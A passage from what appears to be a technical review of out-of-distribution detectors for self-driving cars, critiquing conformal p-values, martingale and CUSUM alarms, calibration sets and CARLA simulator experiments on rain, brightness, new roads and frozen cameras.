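*CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022), a later detector for driving video, uses this form of the p-value. Cai and Koutsoukos, and also Ramakrishna and colleagues, leave out both 1s and divide the count by n. With 2,000 calibration images this hardly matters, except that an image stranger than all of them gets a p-value of exactly zero, which makes the statistic in the next part infinite unless the program replaces the zero. The difference matters more with fewer images. Cai and Koutsoukos had only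 127 calibration images in an experiment with lines painted on the road, and with their formula a 1% threshold would give a false alarm rate of 1.6% there.

A small p-value also has more than one possible explanation. Cai and Koutsoukos point out that the image may be OOD, it may be a rare image from the training distribution, or the training images may not have been drawn independently.

### Betting against the p-values

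The theory also lets a detector combine evidence from several frames. On exchangeable data, conformal p-values behave like independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, provided the program breaks ties at random and adds each new score to the comparison set. A run of small values is therefore evidence that the data have changed.

A martingale measures that evidence as the winnings of a gambler who bets on small p-values. The gambler starts with 1 unit. For some number b between 0 and 1, each p-value multiplies the capital by b·p^(b−1). At b = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5 and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. The average factor over evenly spread p-values is exactly 1, so the bet is fair and the gambler can't expect to gain on familiar data. Nobody knows in advance which b will work best, so the simple mixture martingale divides the starting capital evenly among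 all of them:

M = ∫₀¹ [ ∏ b·pᵢ^(b−1) ] db.

If ten p-values are all 0.5, the expression in brackets is b¹⁰ · 0.5^(10(b−1)) and M is about 0.2, so the gambler has lost about four-fifths of the stake. If all ten are 0.01, M is about 180 million. Both teams use the natural logarithm of M, which is about −1.6 in the first case and 19 in the second.

Ville's inequality limits false alarms from a martingale. If the data are exchangeable, the chance that the martingale ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c, however long it runs. An alarm set at 100 times the starting value would therefore go off falsely on at most 1% of drives, counting each drive from start to finish. For a car, this is much more useful than a limit on the false-alarm rate per frame. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the inequality to monitor deployed AI models.

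The martingale reacts slowly to late changes because its value falls in normal conditions. After an hour of familiar road, the value is close to zero, and a real change has to make up the whole loss before the alarm can sound. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a remedy, a mixture of martingales that start at different times. The mixture responds better to late changes and keeps the false-alarm bound, as long as the p-values are valid.

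The driving detectors handle the problem differently. They compute M from a small batch of p-values at each time step and, in most versions, pass the result to a CUSUM, a running sum that reacts when a quantity stays high:

S₁ = 0, Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Mₜ₋₁ − δ), with an alarm when Sₜ > τ.

δ is an allowance subtracted at every step, and the experiments use the logarithm of M instead of M itself. Ramakrishna and colleagues set δ to 14 and τ to 100. If the logarithm stays at 19, the sum grows by 5 per frame and passes 100 on the 21st frame, after about 1.6 seconds, but if it stays at 13, the sum remains at zero. Ville's inequality doesn't apply to this sum or to a martingale that restarts with each new batch, so neither team can calculate a false alarm rate from its settings.

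### Ten copies of one frame, or ten frames in a row

Cai and Koutsoukos obtain several p-values in two ways. One uses the VAE to generate N random reconstructions of the current frame and computes a p-value for each. They argue that these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed because the reconstructions are exchangeable.

This argument is flawed because the theorem needs the reconstructions to be exchangeable with the calibration images as well as with each other. They aren't, because all ten reconstructions come from one frame, while the calibration images come from different frames. An ordinary frame might score higher than 99% of the calibration images, perhaps because it contains a road sign that the VAE reproduces badly. If the random draws change the score only a little, all ten p-values will be near 0.01 and M will be near 180 million. If the p-values were independent,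 the chance of M reaching that level in a given batch would be at most 1 in 180 million, but here it happens on roughly one ordinary frame in a hundred.

Deep SVDD can't produce such copies, so for that score Cai and Koutsoukos use a sliding window of the last N frames. Ramakrishna and colleagues also use a sliding window, with 20 frames. Consecutive frames are correlated, and Cai and Koutsoukos note that a martingale running over the whole drive would keep growing even on familiar images. They also concede that the p-values inside the window may not be independent or uniformly distributed. They argue that a short window is nearly exchangeable if the camera is much faster than the changes in the scene, because consecutive frames then differ mainly by random noise.

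That defence again covers only exchangeability within the window. The calibration images come from many different moments, but the frames in a window all come from nearly the same moment. In the experiments by Ramakrishna and colleagues, the car moved at 0.5 metres per second and the camera took 13 images per second, so 20 frames covered about 75 centimetres of road. If that stretch looks a little odd and every frame has a p-value of 0.01, the logarithm of M reaches about 39. A faster camera makes the problem worse because the frames are more alike. The CUSUM also makes it worse, because each frame's p-value enters 20 successive values of M and the sum adds them all.

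Cai and Koutsoukos's own results contain a hint of this. With a 20-frame window and an alarm threshold of 16 on the logarithm, one of their 108 in-distribution drives set off a false alarm. If the p-values were independent, any given window would have at most a 1 in 8.9 million chance of passing that threshold. If every drive also lasted about 140 frames, like the one they describe in detail, there would be about 15,000 windows, and the chance of any false alarm would be below 0.2%. A single alarm is weak evidence, and the missing 1s in the p-value formula may have contributed, but the alarm is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the frames in a window are close enough to exchangeable.

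### How much dependence matters

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) illustrates the problem with weather. If a test period begins just after a rare heat spike, its first day will probably be hot too, so the test days are not a random sample of the year's days.

In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how overlapping scores affect false alarms, in forecasting rather than driving. Their martingale is similar to the one above but uses 19 values of b instead of all of them. Each score covered 96 time steps, so consecutive scores shared 95 of their 96 data points, much as consecutive video frames share most of their content. They ran 60 series in a simulation where nothing changed, with an alarm level that should produce at most about 3 false alarms. With overlapping scores, 58 or 59 series raised a false alarm, compared with 2 or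 3 when every score used new data. This test used the textbook martingale with no sliding window, so the overlap alone caused the extra false alarms.

Spacing the scores 96 steps apart removed the overlap and restored the guarantee in the simulation. On five real data streams, the same spacing cut the share of tests that crossed the alarm level from about 65% to about 4%, although the guarantee does not cover those streams. A car could also space out its scores, but it would take longer to gather evidence. If frames had to be two seconds apart to count as separate evidence, collecting ten would take 18 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel 250 metres.

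Dependence affects a single p-value much less. In *Predictive inference for time series*, Barber and Pananjady (2025) studied conformal methods on series whose statistical behaviour is constant over time. In their simulations, the excess error grew roughly in proportion to t/n, where t is the number of steps over which the data remain dependent and n is the number of calibration points. They also proved a bound of this kind for a broad class of such series. So with a large and varied calibration set, the share of ordinary frames with a p-value below 0.05 may well be close to 5% over a long drive. But these frames arrive in bunches, which can trigger false alarms because the martingale and the CUSUM are designed to react to them.

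Even the result for single p-values gives little assurance about false alarms in the CARLA experiments. Ramakrishna and colleagues took their calibration images from only eight scenes. If the dependence lasts as long as a scene, t/n is about one-eighth, which is large compared with a 5% target.

### Tests that allow for drift

Some newer methods relax the exchangeability assumption. *SPACE* (2026), a forecasting method, makes it only within the current regime, the period since the last detected change. In driving, a regime might be a stretch of steady weather on one kind of road. This would stop old conditions from distorting the comparison, but the frames within a regime would still overlap.

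Prinster and colleagues weight the calibration points unequally so that the test can adapt to a mild change in the inputs and raise an alarm only for a harmful one. Their example is a model that predicts sepsis in hospital patients. A shift towards younger patients, who are familiar to the model and whose risk is easier to predict, should not raise an alarm, but a shift to much older patients should. A similar test in a car would tolerate slightly more rain than usual. However, their main test compares each prediction with the correct answer, and a car in traffic doesn't receive the true distance to the vehicle ahead just after estimating it. A version that uses only the inputs can detect a change but can't determine whether it is harmful.

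*Betting on Moments* (2026) proposes a new martingale for detecting violations of exchangeability, and Ville's inequality still limits its false alarms. Better bets can detect a change sooner, but they don't help if the car's ordinary video already violates exchangeability.

### Calibration images that look too normal

The p-value is only as reliable as the calibration set. The easiest way to make a calibration set is to sample the training images at random, as Cai and Koutsoukos did for the painted-line experiment. But neighboring video frames are nearly identical, so almost every calibration image has near-duplicates among the images used to train the encoder. The encoder has in effect already seen the calibration images, so they tend to get low scores. Frames from a new drive in the same conditions can score higher, which lowers their p-values and causes false alarms.

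For their braking experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos instead collected 2,040 calibration images from new simulations, which is the better practice. Ramakrishna and colleagues took their calibration images from the training scenes and don't describe how they chose them. If they chose at random, almost all of the calibration images would have had near-duplicates in the encoder's training data, because consecutive images were less than 4 centimetres apart.

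Even when the calibration images are independent, a detector's true false alarm rate depends on which images were collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) explain in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the bound ε applies to the average over all the calibration sets designers might have collected. A car's designers collect only one, and the rate it gives may be above ε. With 127 independent images, a detector set to 5% will typically have a true false alarm rate between 3% and 7%. With 2,000 independent images, the range narrows to about 4.5% to 5.5%, but 2,000 frames from eight scenes are not independent and behave more like a much smaller set. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that hold for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, but a detector that uses them misses more real outliers.

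The final settings of both driving detectors come from trial and error. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for values of δ and τ that kept the average detection delay under 25 frames, and they mention no separate set of drives for the search. Ramakrishna and colleagues chose their values by looking at false positives in several trial runs. This is a normal way to tune an alarm, but any confidence in the false alarm rate then has to come from the test drives. Kaur and colleagues nevertheless credit both detectors with guarantees on false detection, which is true at most of the p-value for a single frame.

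### Fisher's method and the CODiT bound

CODiT comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. It judges windows of 16 frames instead of single images, and it draws one calibration window at random from each calibration drive, so these windows don't overlap. But the CARLA experiment had only 13 calibration drives, and so only 13 windows. No p-value could be lower than 1/14, or about 7%, so a single p-value could never trigger an alarm at a 5% threshold.

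To get past this limit, CODiT computes 20 p-values for each window. Each uses a randomly chosen alteration of the frame order or speed and a new draw of calibration windows. Fisher's method then combines them. If t is the product of n p-values, the combined p-value is

t · Σ (−ln t)ⁱ / i!, with i running from 0 to n − 1.

For example, two p-values of 0.1 have a product of 0.01 and a combined p-value of 0.056. The ten p-values of 0.5 from the earlier example combine to about 0.84, and the ten of 0.01 combine to about 3 in 100 billion. If the individual p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the combined p-value is also evenly spread, so a detector that raises an alarm when it falls below ε has a false alarm probability of at most ε. Kaur and colleagues state this as a theorem about a single window from the training distribution.

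The 20 p-values may not be independent, because they use separate random draws but all describe the same window. If that window is ordinary but hard for the network, many of them will be small together. In the extreme case where all 20 are equal, a 5% threshold would raise an alarm on about 25% of ordinary windows. Kaur and colleagues checked the false alarm rate on real videos of cars, using five p-values per window, and on average it matched ε, so the dependence may be mild in practice. However, their check used every overlapping calibration window, while the theorem assumes one per drive.

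The bound also applies only to a single window. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that extending it to a sequence of windows would require a new calibration set for each one, which is too slow for a car. They reuse the same sets and accept that the average false alarm rate may then exceed ε.

Reusing a calibration set makes the p-values of different inputs slightly dependent, since an unlucky set shifts all of them the same way. By a formula from Bates and colleagues, Fisher's method set to a 5% false alarm rate gives false alarms 20.5% of the time when it combines three times as many inputs as there are calibration points. With a 20-frame window and 2,000 calibration images, the rate is only about 5.1%, so the effect is negligible over a second or two of driving. It would rise to around 37% for a test that pooled an hour of video. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized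 Closed Testing* (2023) gives a corrected threshold that accounts for the shared calibration set, but not for correlation between frames.

### Missed detections

None of these bounds limits how often a detector misses an unfamiliar scene. A program that ignored the camera and gave every image a random score would satisfy the conformal theorem. At ε = 5% it would raise an alarm on 5% of familiar images and 5% of unfamiliar ones.

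A sensible score can also miss a shift in the data completely. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) simulated pairs of numbers, x and y, and scored each pair by how probable y was given x. When the averages of x and y both moved from 0 to 2, the martingale passed 10²⁵⁵. When they moved much further, to 20 for x and 10 for y, the p-values stayed evenly spread and the martingale didn't grow. No other way of betting on those p-values could have revealed the larger shift, because it preserved the relationship between x and y, which was all the score measured.

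In that example, failing to detect the change was harmless, because predictions of y from x remained as good as before. In driving, however, a change that barely affects the output of the detector's encoder may still make the car steer badly. The β-VAE detector that rated a new town as more normal than the familiar ones had this kind of problem.

Prashant and Easwaran (2022), in *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*, aimed to bound the misses. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" and describes guarantees of the form "with confidence 1 − δ, the error rate is below ε" (this δ is unrelated to the one in the CUSUM). They trained a VAE on CARLA images of one dry, bright road segment and used 200 of the 1,600 images as the calibration set. Their detector accepts an image if its latent variables fall where calibration images are dense enough. To get the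 bound, they drew a million random points from the VAE's latent distribution, counted how many the detector rejected, and added a margin for sampling error. The detector rejected 43,235 points, or 4.32%, and they report a bound of 4.33% at 99.9999% confidence.

These points represent familiar images, so the rejected ones are false alarms. The calculation doesn't use the available images with rain, low light or other roads. Prashant and Easwaran explain that sampling from the distribution of all OOD data is infeasible, so they substitute a quantity they can sample. The substitute doesn't measure misses. A detector that accepted every image would miss every unfamiliar scene, but it would reject none of the million points and get a bound of about 0.003%.

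The result is more reasonable as a bound on false alarms, with two reservations. First, it applies to points that the VAE generates, which may differ from what a camera records on a familiar road. Second, the published formula multiplies the number of rejections by 0.9725 to allow for mistakes by the conformal test, and for large samples this puts the computed bound below the rejection rate it is meant to bound. With the million-point figures, the printed formula gives 4.31%. The paper also reports 500 trials at each of four confidence levels, in which the observed rate exceeded the bound less often than δ allowed. Those trials test the sampling arithmetic and involve no unfamiliar images either.

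A bound on misses would require some assumption about what unfamiliar scenes look like. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* treats whether PAC guarantees for OOD detection are possible as an open problem and investigates the conditions under which they could exist. For the detectors described here, the only evidence about misses comes from testing them on unfamiliar scenes and counting how many they fail to flag.

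## Simulator experiments on brightness, rain and new roads

An experimenter needs scenes that are known to be unfamiliar in order to count missed detections. A simulator can supply them on demand, because the experimenter can train the detector on part of a setting's range and then move the setting outside that part. Cai and Koutsoukos did this with rain, using an emergency braking system.

### Emergency braking in increasing rain

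The simulated car approaches a stopped car from about 100 metres away at 90 to 100 km/h. A perception network uses the camera image to estimate the distance between them 20 times a second. A second network, trained by trial and error, uses that distance and the car's speed to set the brakes. The goal is to stop 1 to 3 metres short of the other car. During training, the rain stayed between 0 and 20 on CARLA's 100-point scale, and within that range the distance estimates were off by about half a metre on average. In one drive under familiar conditions, the car braked from 97 km/h and stopped after seven seconds, just under 2 metres from the other car.

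In the test drives, the rain gets heavier during the approach. It starts at a level between 0 and 10, begins to rise after 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and climbs by 0.1 to 0.5 points per frame for about four seconds. Cai and Koutsoukos ran 200 drives and counted the 92 in which the rain level passed 20 as out-of-distribution (OOD). The level stayed below 20 in the other 108.

The researchers show one of the 92 drives in detail. The rain passed 20 after two seconds, the error in the estimated distance grew to almost 11 metres, and the car hit the one in front. That error is several times the gap the brakes were meant to leave, so it fairly clearly caused the crash. The test doesn't show how many of the other drives would have ended in a crash, because the researchers stopped each run when an alarm sounded.

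They tested both their scores, the VAE's reconstruction error and the Deep SVDD distance, with batches of 5, 10 or 20 p-values. For each batch size they report two alarm settings, one of which triggered the alarm sooner on average. The table gives the number of false alarms in the 108 familiar drives.

| Score | p-values per batch | Faster setting | Slower setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 5 | 2 | 0 |
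| Reconstruction error | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Reconstruction error | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Deep SVDD | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Deep SVDD | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Deep SVDD | 20 | 1 | 0 |

None of the twelve settings missed any of the 92 OOD drives. The result is stronger because the rain rose gradually, so a typical alarm probably came while the rain was still in the twenties, not far above the training limit. The longest average delay was about 20 frames, and in that time the rain rises by only 2 points on the gentlest slope and 10 on the steepest.

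The 92 OOD drives also begin with a stretch of familiar rain, but the false alarm counts cover only the other 108 drives. It isn't clear how Cai and Koutsoukos treated an alarm that sounded in an OOD drive before the rain passed level 20. If the program had drawn every value evenly from its stated range, about 155 of the 200 drives would have passed that level, not 92. Gentle slopes were probably more common than the description suggests, but the paper doesn't report how far past 20 the rain went.

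### What 108 quiet drives can support

Six of the twelve settings produced no false alarms. That doesn't make their false alarm rate zero. If each familiar drive has a probability q of a false alarm, and the drives are independent, the chance of seeing none in 108 is

(1 − q)¹⁰⁸.

This falls to 5% when q is 2.7%, so the result rules out rates above about 3% per drive at 95% confidence, but not lower rates.

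Three per cent is a high rate when converted into false alarms per hour, because a drive lasts only about seven seconds. The 108 drives total 12.6 minutes, or 0.21 hours. If false alarms arrive at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in that time is e^(−0.21λ), which falls to 5% at λ = 14. Seeing no false alarms in these drives is therefore compatible with a rate of one every four or five minutes. For the settings with two false alarms, the best estimate is about 10 an hour and the upper bound is about 30.

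Longer tests would tighten the bound in proportion. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below one an hour would take three hours without a false alarm, or about 1,540 drives of this kind. Similarly, zero misses in 92 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 3.2%.

Even these bounds assume that the researchers fixed the alarm settings before they saw the drives. Cai and Koutsoukos mention no separate drives for tuning, so the settings that gave no false alarms may have done so partly by luck. A detector that raises a false alarm on one drive in a hundred has about a one in three chance of raising none in 108 drives. Someone who tries several settings with that false alarm rate will fairly easily find one that raises none.

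The bounds also apply only to this manoeuvre. The paper describes variation in starting speed, distance and rain, but every drive is an approach to a stopped car. An hour of ordinary driving would include junctions, bridges and oncoming headlights, and could produce many more than 14 false alarms.

### How experimenters change rain and brightness

Rain is simpler to test because CARLA has a setting for it, but each experiment decides what counts as heavy. Cai and Koutsoukos trained on rain levels up to 20, and Ramakrishna and colleagues on levels up to 50, so level 40 is out-of-distribution (OOD) in the first study and familiar in the second. The two studies' miss rates therefore can't be compared directly.

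Experiments also differ in what changes along with the rain. *ReSonAte* (2021), a study of runtime risk estimation from Ramakrishna and colleagues' laboratory, drew values for cloud, rain and puddles at random between 0 and 100, so heavy rain could fall from a clear sky. The simulated radar also became noisier as the rain increased. CARLA's documented weather doesn't add radar noise, so the researchers probably added it themselves. The noise makes the radar a less reliable backup than it is in an unmodified simulator.

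Brightness is less straightforward to change because none of the fourteen weather variables in CARLA's source code controls it. There are roughly three ways to make a picture brighter.

One way to change image brightness in CARLA is to move the sun, which also changes the shadows. Another is to adjust the simulated camera. CARLA's *Sensors reference* lists settings for shutter speed, aperture, sensitivity and exposure, where each added unit of exposure doubles the brightness. By default, the camera also adjusts its exposure automatically, which would partly cancel a change in the sun. The third way is to edit the pixels after CARLA renders a normal image.

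Ramakrishna and colleagues don't explain how they changed the brightness, but they probably edited the pixels with OpenCV, an image-processing library, as *ReSonAte* did. They didn't move the sun, which stayed at 90 degrees, directly overhead, in every scene they list. Their scale is a percentage on which 0 is the normal picture, and this fits pixel editing better than any of the camera settings.

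If the experiments changed brightness by editing the camera images, "60% brightness" resembles an overexposed camera more than a low sun. The edit raises the pixel values until some reach their maximum, so pale road markings and sky can merge into white. It adds no glare or long shadows, and the camera's automatic exposure cannot correct the picture. The car can still fail. In one *ReSonAte* run, the brightness rose after 27 seconds and the car crashed 11 seconds later. But the change is easy to detect because all the pixels shift together.

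A program that averaged the pixel values would probably detect the change in brightness too. *ReSonAte* used checks about as simple for two other camera faults. It detected blur by measuring how sharp the edges in the image were, and a blocked lens by looking for large connected areas of black pixels. These checks reached F1 scores of 99% and 97%. Ramakrishna and colleagues didn't include a simple brightness check among their baselines, so their results can't show whether a β-VAE is needed for this feature.

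### Five test scenes

Ramakrishna and colleagues wrote a small scene description language to produce their scenes. A file lists the sun angle, cloud, rain, brightness and road segment, each with a fixed value or a range, and a program draws values from the ranges and sets up the scene in CARLA. The team found existing scene description languages, such as Scenic, poorly suited to producing partitions.

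The training data consist of eight scenes of 750 images each. If the car recorded them at 0.5 metres per second, the speed of the test drives, each scene lasted 58 seconds and covered 29 metres. Together, the scenes would then amount to less than eight minutes of driving over only about 230 metres, some of it along the same stretches of road.

Each of the five test scenes has 260 images, or 20 seconds and 10 metres of road.

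| Test scene | Rain | Brightness | Road segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| High rain | 40, then 60 | 0 | 2 |
| High brightness | 0 | 25, then 60 | 2 |
| Rain and brightness | 50, then 75 | 40, then 60 | 2 |
| New road | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The paper gives the time of the change as 2 seconds in the text and 20 seconds in a caption. The 2-second figure must be right, since the scenes are only 20 seconds long.

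In the nominal scene, neither the detector nor the two reasoners raised an alarm. When only the rain changed, the detector and the rain reasoner responded, while the brightness reasoner's output stayed low. When only the brightness changed, the detector and the brightness reasoner responded, and the rain reasoner's output changed slightly but stayed below its threshold. Both reasoners responded when both features changed. On the new road, the detector responded at once but the reasoners didn't, so the system attributed the alarm to something other than rain or brightness.

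The table of settings includes road 3 in the training range, but the text places the training scenes only on roads 1 and 2. If the text is right, the nominal scene, which was on road 3, was also on a new road. It would then be hard to explain why the detector did not react on road 3 but reacted instantly on road 7, unless road 3 looks like the first two.

The scene with both changes starts at rain 50 and brightness 40. No training scene came close to that combination. The rainy scenes had a brightness of at most 10, and the bright ones had rain of at most 5. The opening seconds are unfamiliar in this sense, but the team's rule counts them as familiar because it checks each feature separately. The detector raised no alarm there, but that isn't strong evidence that it had learned to accept the combination, because the stretch lasts 26 frames, barely longer than the detector's 20-frame window.

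Ramakrishna and colleagues also tested whether the system notices a change relative to the preceding images, using three longer, 50-second scenes. They average the divergence score over the last 20 frames, subtract 0.75, and add the result to a cumulative sum (CUSUM) with an alarm threshold of 1.2. The nominal scene produced no alarm, while a rise in brightness at 17.5 seconds in the second scene triggered one. In the third scene, the team reports that the system identified both the start and the end of a 20-second bright period.

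As written, though, the method adds to the sum whenever the average score is above 0.75, without comparing the current image with earlier ones. A drive that was too bright from the first frame would therefore also set it off. All three scenes begin in familiar conditions, so a test for high scores and a test for changes in the score give the same result.

### Which design choices mattered

The most informative part of the paper compares ways to build the detector. The team searched for VAE settings that optimized either the mutual information gap (MIG) or the ordinary VAE training objective, then used either a few selected latent variables or all of them. They measured F1 on three scenes: nominal, new road, and rain with brightness. Minimum sensitivity is the lower of the detector's scores on the two scenes where a single feature changes.

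| Search goal | Search method | n and β | Latent variables used | F1 | Minimum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | Bayesian or grid | 30 and 1.4 | 5 | 96.98% | 96% |
| MIG | Random | 40 and 1.5 | 5 | 80.75% | 35% |
| VAE objective | Bayesian | 30 and 1.0 | 5 | 95.83% | 63% |
| VAE objective | Bayesian | 30 and 1.0 | All 30 | 85.89% | 73% |
| VAE objective | Grid | 40 and 1.0 | 5 | 84.65% | 54% |
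| VAE objective | Grid | 40 and 1.0 | All 40 | 68.96% | 42% |
| VAE objective | Random | 30 and 1.2 | 5 | 94.90% | 71% |
| VAE objective | Random | 30 and 1.2 | All 30 | 89.73% | 53% |

The complete method reached an F1 of 96.98%, against 85.89% for the same type of search without partitions. About ten points of this gain come from selecting the latent variables, and only about one comes from pursuing disentanglement with MIG and a higher β. The two detectors differ in both the search goal and the number of latent variables, but the table also includes an intermediate detector, an ordinary VAE (β = 1.0) with five selected latent variables, which already reached 95.83%. Selection also raised F1 in the other two pairs, by 5 and 16 points.

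The evidence for MIG is the minimum sensitivity in the table's last column, which was 96% with MIG and Bayesian search and at most 73% for detectors built without MIG. The search for disentanglement may therefore have helped with changes in rain alone or brightness alone, as its designers intended. But the random search also used MIG, and its minimum sensitivity was the lowest in the table, at 35%.

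Each row seems to come from a single trained network, and there are signs that retraining would change the numbers. The grid search tried every pair of settings, including the pair that Bayesian search preferred for the same goal, but chose a different one, probably because the same settings give slightly different results each time a network is trained. The two resulting five-variable detectors differ by 11 points of F1, so a one-point difference elsewhere in the table means very little.

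A useless detector that raised an alarm on every frame would have an F1 of 78%, with 63% precision and 100% recall, assuming F1 is calculated on the pooled frames of the three scenes. The nominal scene has 260 familiar frames, the new road has 260 OOD frames, and the remaining scene has 26 familiar and 234 OOD frames. One detector in the table scored below 78%, and two scored only a few points above it.

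A detector whose only mistake was reacting 13 frames late in both OOD scenes would score about 97%. The average delay was close to 13 frames, so delay alone would produce roughly the winning score of 96.98%. The best detector had almost no room to improve in these scenes, and separating it from other good detectors would require a harder test.

### The baselines and the new road

Ramakrishna and colleagues compared their detector with Deep SVDD and a VAE that uses reconstruction error. They trained two versions of each, one on images with varied rain and one on images with varied brightness. They also combined each pair into a chain that raises an alarm if either version does.

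When one feature changed, the classifier trained on the other feature had mostly zero precision and recall, while the chains did better. The zeros are surprising because a classifier trained only on pictures with varied rain ought to flag an extremely bright picture as unfamiliar too. Either the classifier missed the change, or the scoring did not count an alarm about the "wrong" feature as correct.

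The results on the new road suggest that the scoring explains at least part of the difference. All the baselines raised an alarm there, and the team counted these as false alarms because the rain and brightness were normal. The baselines' precision was about 1%, compared with 46% for the β-VAE. But the road was OOD by the team's own definition, so the baselines were right to flag it as unfamiliar. They couldn't indicate that the cause was neither rain nor brightness, but they weren't designed to.

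The 46% is hard to interpret, but it most likely measures how often the system named the cause correctly, which would mean the system was wrong or undecided more than half the time. By the paper's swapped formula, the 46% is what other researchers call recall, and the β-VAE would have caught fewer than half of the OOD frames on the new road. That conflicts with the F1 of 96.98%, which includes the same scene. With a recall of 46% there, the pooled F1 could not exceed about 84%, even if the detector were perfect in the other two scenes. Ordinary precision doesn't fit either, because more than half of the alarms would then have come on familiar frames, and a scene on a new road has few or none.

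The comparison omits an obvious baseline, a single Deep SVDD trained on all eight scenes. Cai and Koutsoukos used that kind of detector for rain and missed none of their 92 drives. It would not identify a cause, but including it would show whether the β-VAE is any better at the more basic task of detecting that something is wrong.

### How much weight the five scenes can carry

The team ran each scene 20 times for the comparison with the baselines. Repeating a scene measures the simulator's variation, not how well the detector works in new conditions. The tests still included only one change in rain, one in brightness, one in both and one new road.

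The test included only one new road, so detecting it gives little evidence about the detection rate. A detector that recognised only 5% of new roads would still have a 5% chance of recognising this one, so at 95% confidence the result rules out only rates below 5%. The nominal scene gives similarly little evidence about false alarms. Even if the team ran it 20 times without a false alarm and each run counted as new evidence, the total would be under seven minutes, which is compatible with a rate of 27 false alarms an hour.

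The new road probably didn't test the right thing either. A detector trained on a couple of hundred metres of road has had little chance to learn which differences between streets are normal, so nearly any other street would be unfamiliar to it. Because real cars drive down new streets every day, it would be more useful to show that the detector raises an alarm on a strange street but not on an ordinary new one, which can't be done with only one road.

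Ramakrishna and colleagues probably carried the alarm settings over from their earlier work-in-progress paper, which makes it less of a concern that tuning on trial runs fitted them to the five test scenes. The earlier paper has exactly the same window length, allowances and thresholds, for a different network trained on different images. They chose these values because they gave a false positive rate below 1% on six scenes, and the resulting detector had an F1 of about 91%. Those six scenes covered the same kinds of change as the later five, so the later experiment was not an entirely new test of the settings.

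The size of the changes matters more. Rain jumps from 40 to 60 between two frames, and brightness from 25 to 60. Jumps this large are the easiest changes to detect, because the score moves from normal to extreme at once. Real rain can start suddenly, for instance when a car leaves a tunnel, but it often builds up over minutes. The test has no scene just past the limit, at rain 52 or 55, where a detector's result is most likely to be unclear. The gradual rain in the braking experiment is a harder test in this respect, though it still rises by 2 to 10 points a second.

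Cai and Koutsoukos tested 200 separate drives but only one feature, rain, while Ramakrishna and colleagues tested several features with one example of each. The evidence that latent-space detectors recognise simulated rain above the training range is therefore fairly good. For brightness and new roads, the experiments show only that detection is possible.

### Other CARLA studies of weather and light

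*ReSonAte* used a wider range of conditions, with 46 validation scenes that varied in cloud, rain and puddles, some of them with added brightness, blur or a partly blocked camera. Its detector was a β-VAE with 100 latent variables and β = 1.2, trained on 6,000 images of clear and rainy scenes. The detector used reconstruction error, which Ramakrishna and colleagues describe as less reliable, and reached an F1 of 98% for high brightness. The test scenes differ, so this doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good, but it fits the suspicion that almost any detector can easily detect a large, uniform change in brightness.

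*Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022), a later study with a similar detector, used a test set that included training images as well as images showing high brightness, bad weather and camera faults. Using training images as the familiar examples in a test is a mistake because it makes false alarms look rarer than they would be on a new drive in the same conditions.

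*Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts* (2024) shows a simulated accident in CARLA's Town 10 in which excessive brightness, meaning high pixel values, made a driving model less accurate. The paper aims to measure the distance between the training data and new data, and to find how large that distance can be while the model's predictions remain safe to use. This avoids a sharp cutoff at the edge of the training range. A driving model may tolerate slightly more brightness than it was trained on, and an alarm just outside that range would then correctly flag unfamiliar data but would not help the car.

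The original reasoners had no built-in order from light rain to heavy. *Interpretable Latent Space for Meteorological Out-of-Distribution Detection via Weak Supervision* adds two terms to the VAE's training objective so that one latent variable, chosen in advance, sorts images by rain intensity. Labels for a quarter of the training images were enough. The researchers tested the method on CARLA and on Duckietown, a platform of small robot cars, generating rain differently for each, and report gains of at least 15 points in F1 and precision over existing methods. Using two rain generators strengthens the test, because a detector that had only learned how one program draws rain would probably do worse with the other.

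Neither of the two main experiments tested night or fog, although CARLA can simulate both. The sun stayed overhead in every scene of the five-scene test, and the braking experiment varied only the rain. The results may not apply to night and fog, at least for detectors based on reconstruction error. Heavy rain and a strong increase in brightness both tend to raise this error, because rain adds streaks that a decoder has to reproduce and brightness moves every pixel away from its usual value. Darkness and fog instead remove detail, and a nearly black or uniformly grey image can be easier to reproduce than a sunny street. If the error for such an image falls below the normal range, a detector that reacts only to high scores will not flag it.

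## Simulator experiments on motion, objects and unusual combinations

Heavy rain and strong brightness change the whole image, so they are visible in a single frame. Other hazards leave each frame looking normal or nearly normal, such as a frozen camera, a skidding car, a barrel that takes up a few hundred pixels of an ordinary street, or a stop sign that is part of an advertisement. A detector that compresses one whole image at a time tends to miss these, so researchers have built detectors that use motion, individual objects or how the parts of a scene fit together.

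### A camera that repeats one frame

Kaur and colleagues call a sequence of frames a temporal OOD if it is unfamiliar only because of how the frames follow each other. Their simplest example is a replay, in which the camera gets stuck on one image and keeps sending it. They simulated this in 27 ordinary CARLA drives in clear daylight by picking a random frame in each drive and replacing every later frame with it.

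The VAE detector of Cai and Koutsoukos and the β-VAE detector of Ramakrishna and colleagues both did poorly on these drives, as expected, since both score frames one at a time. A repeated frame gets roughly the same p-value every time, and if that value is 0.5, each copy makes the drive look more normal. The alarm sounds only if the camera freezes on a frame that already looked odd.

CODiT, their own detector, scores windows of 16 frames. It alters each window in one of five ways, chosen at random: it skips every second frame (double speed), shuffles the frames, reverses them, reverses only the second half, or leaves them alone. A network trained on ordinary drives then guesses which alteration it received, by giving each of the five a probability. The nonconformity score is

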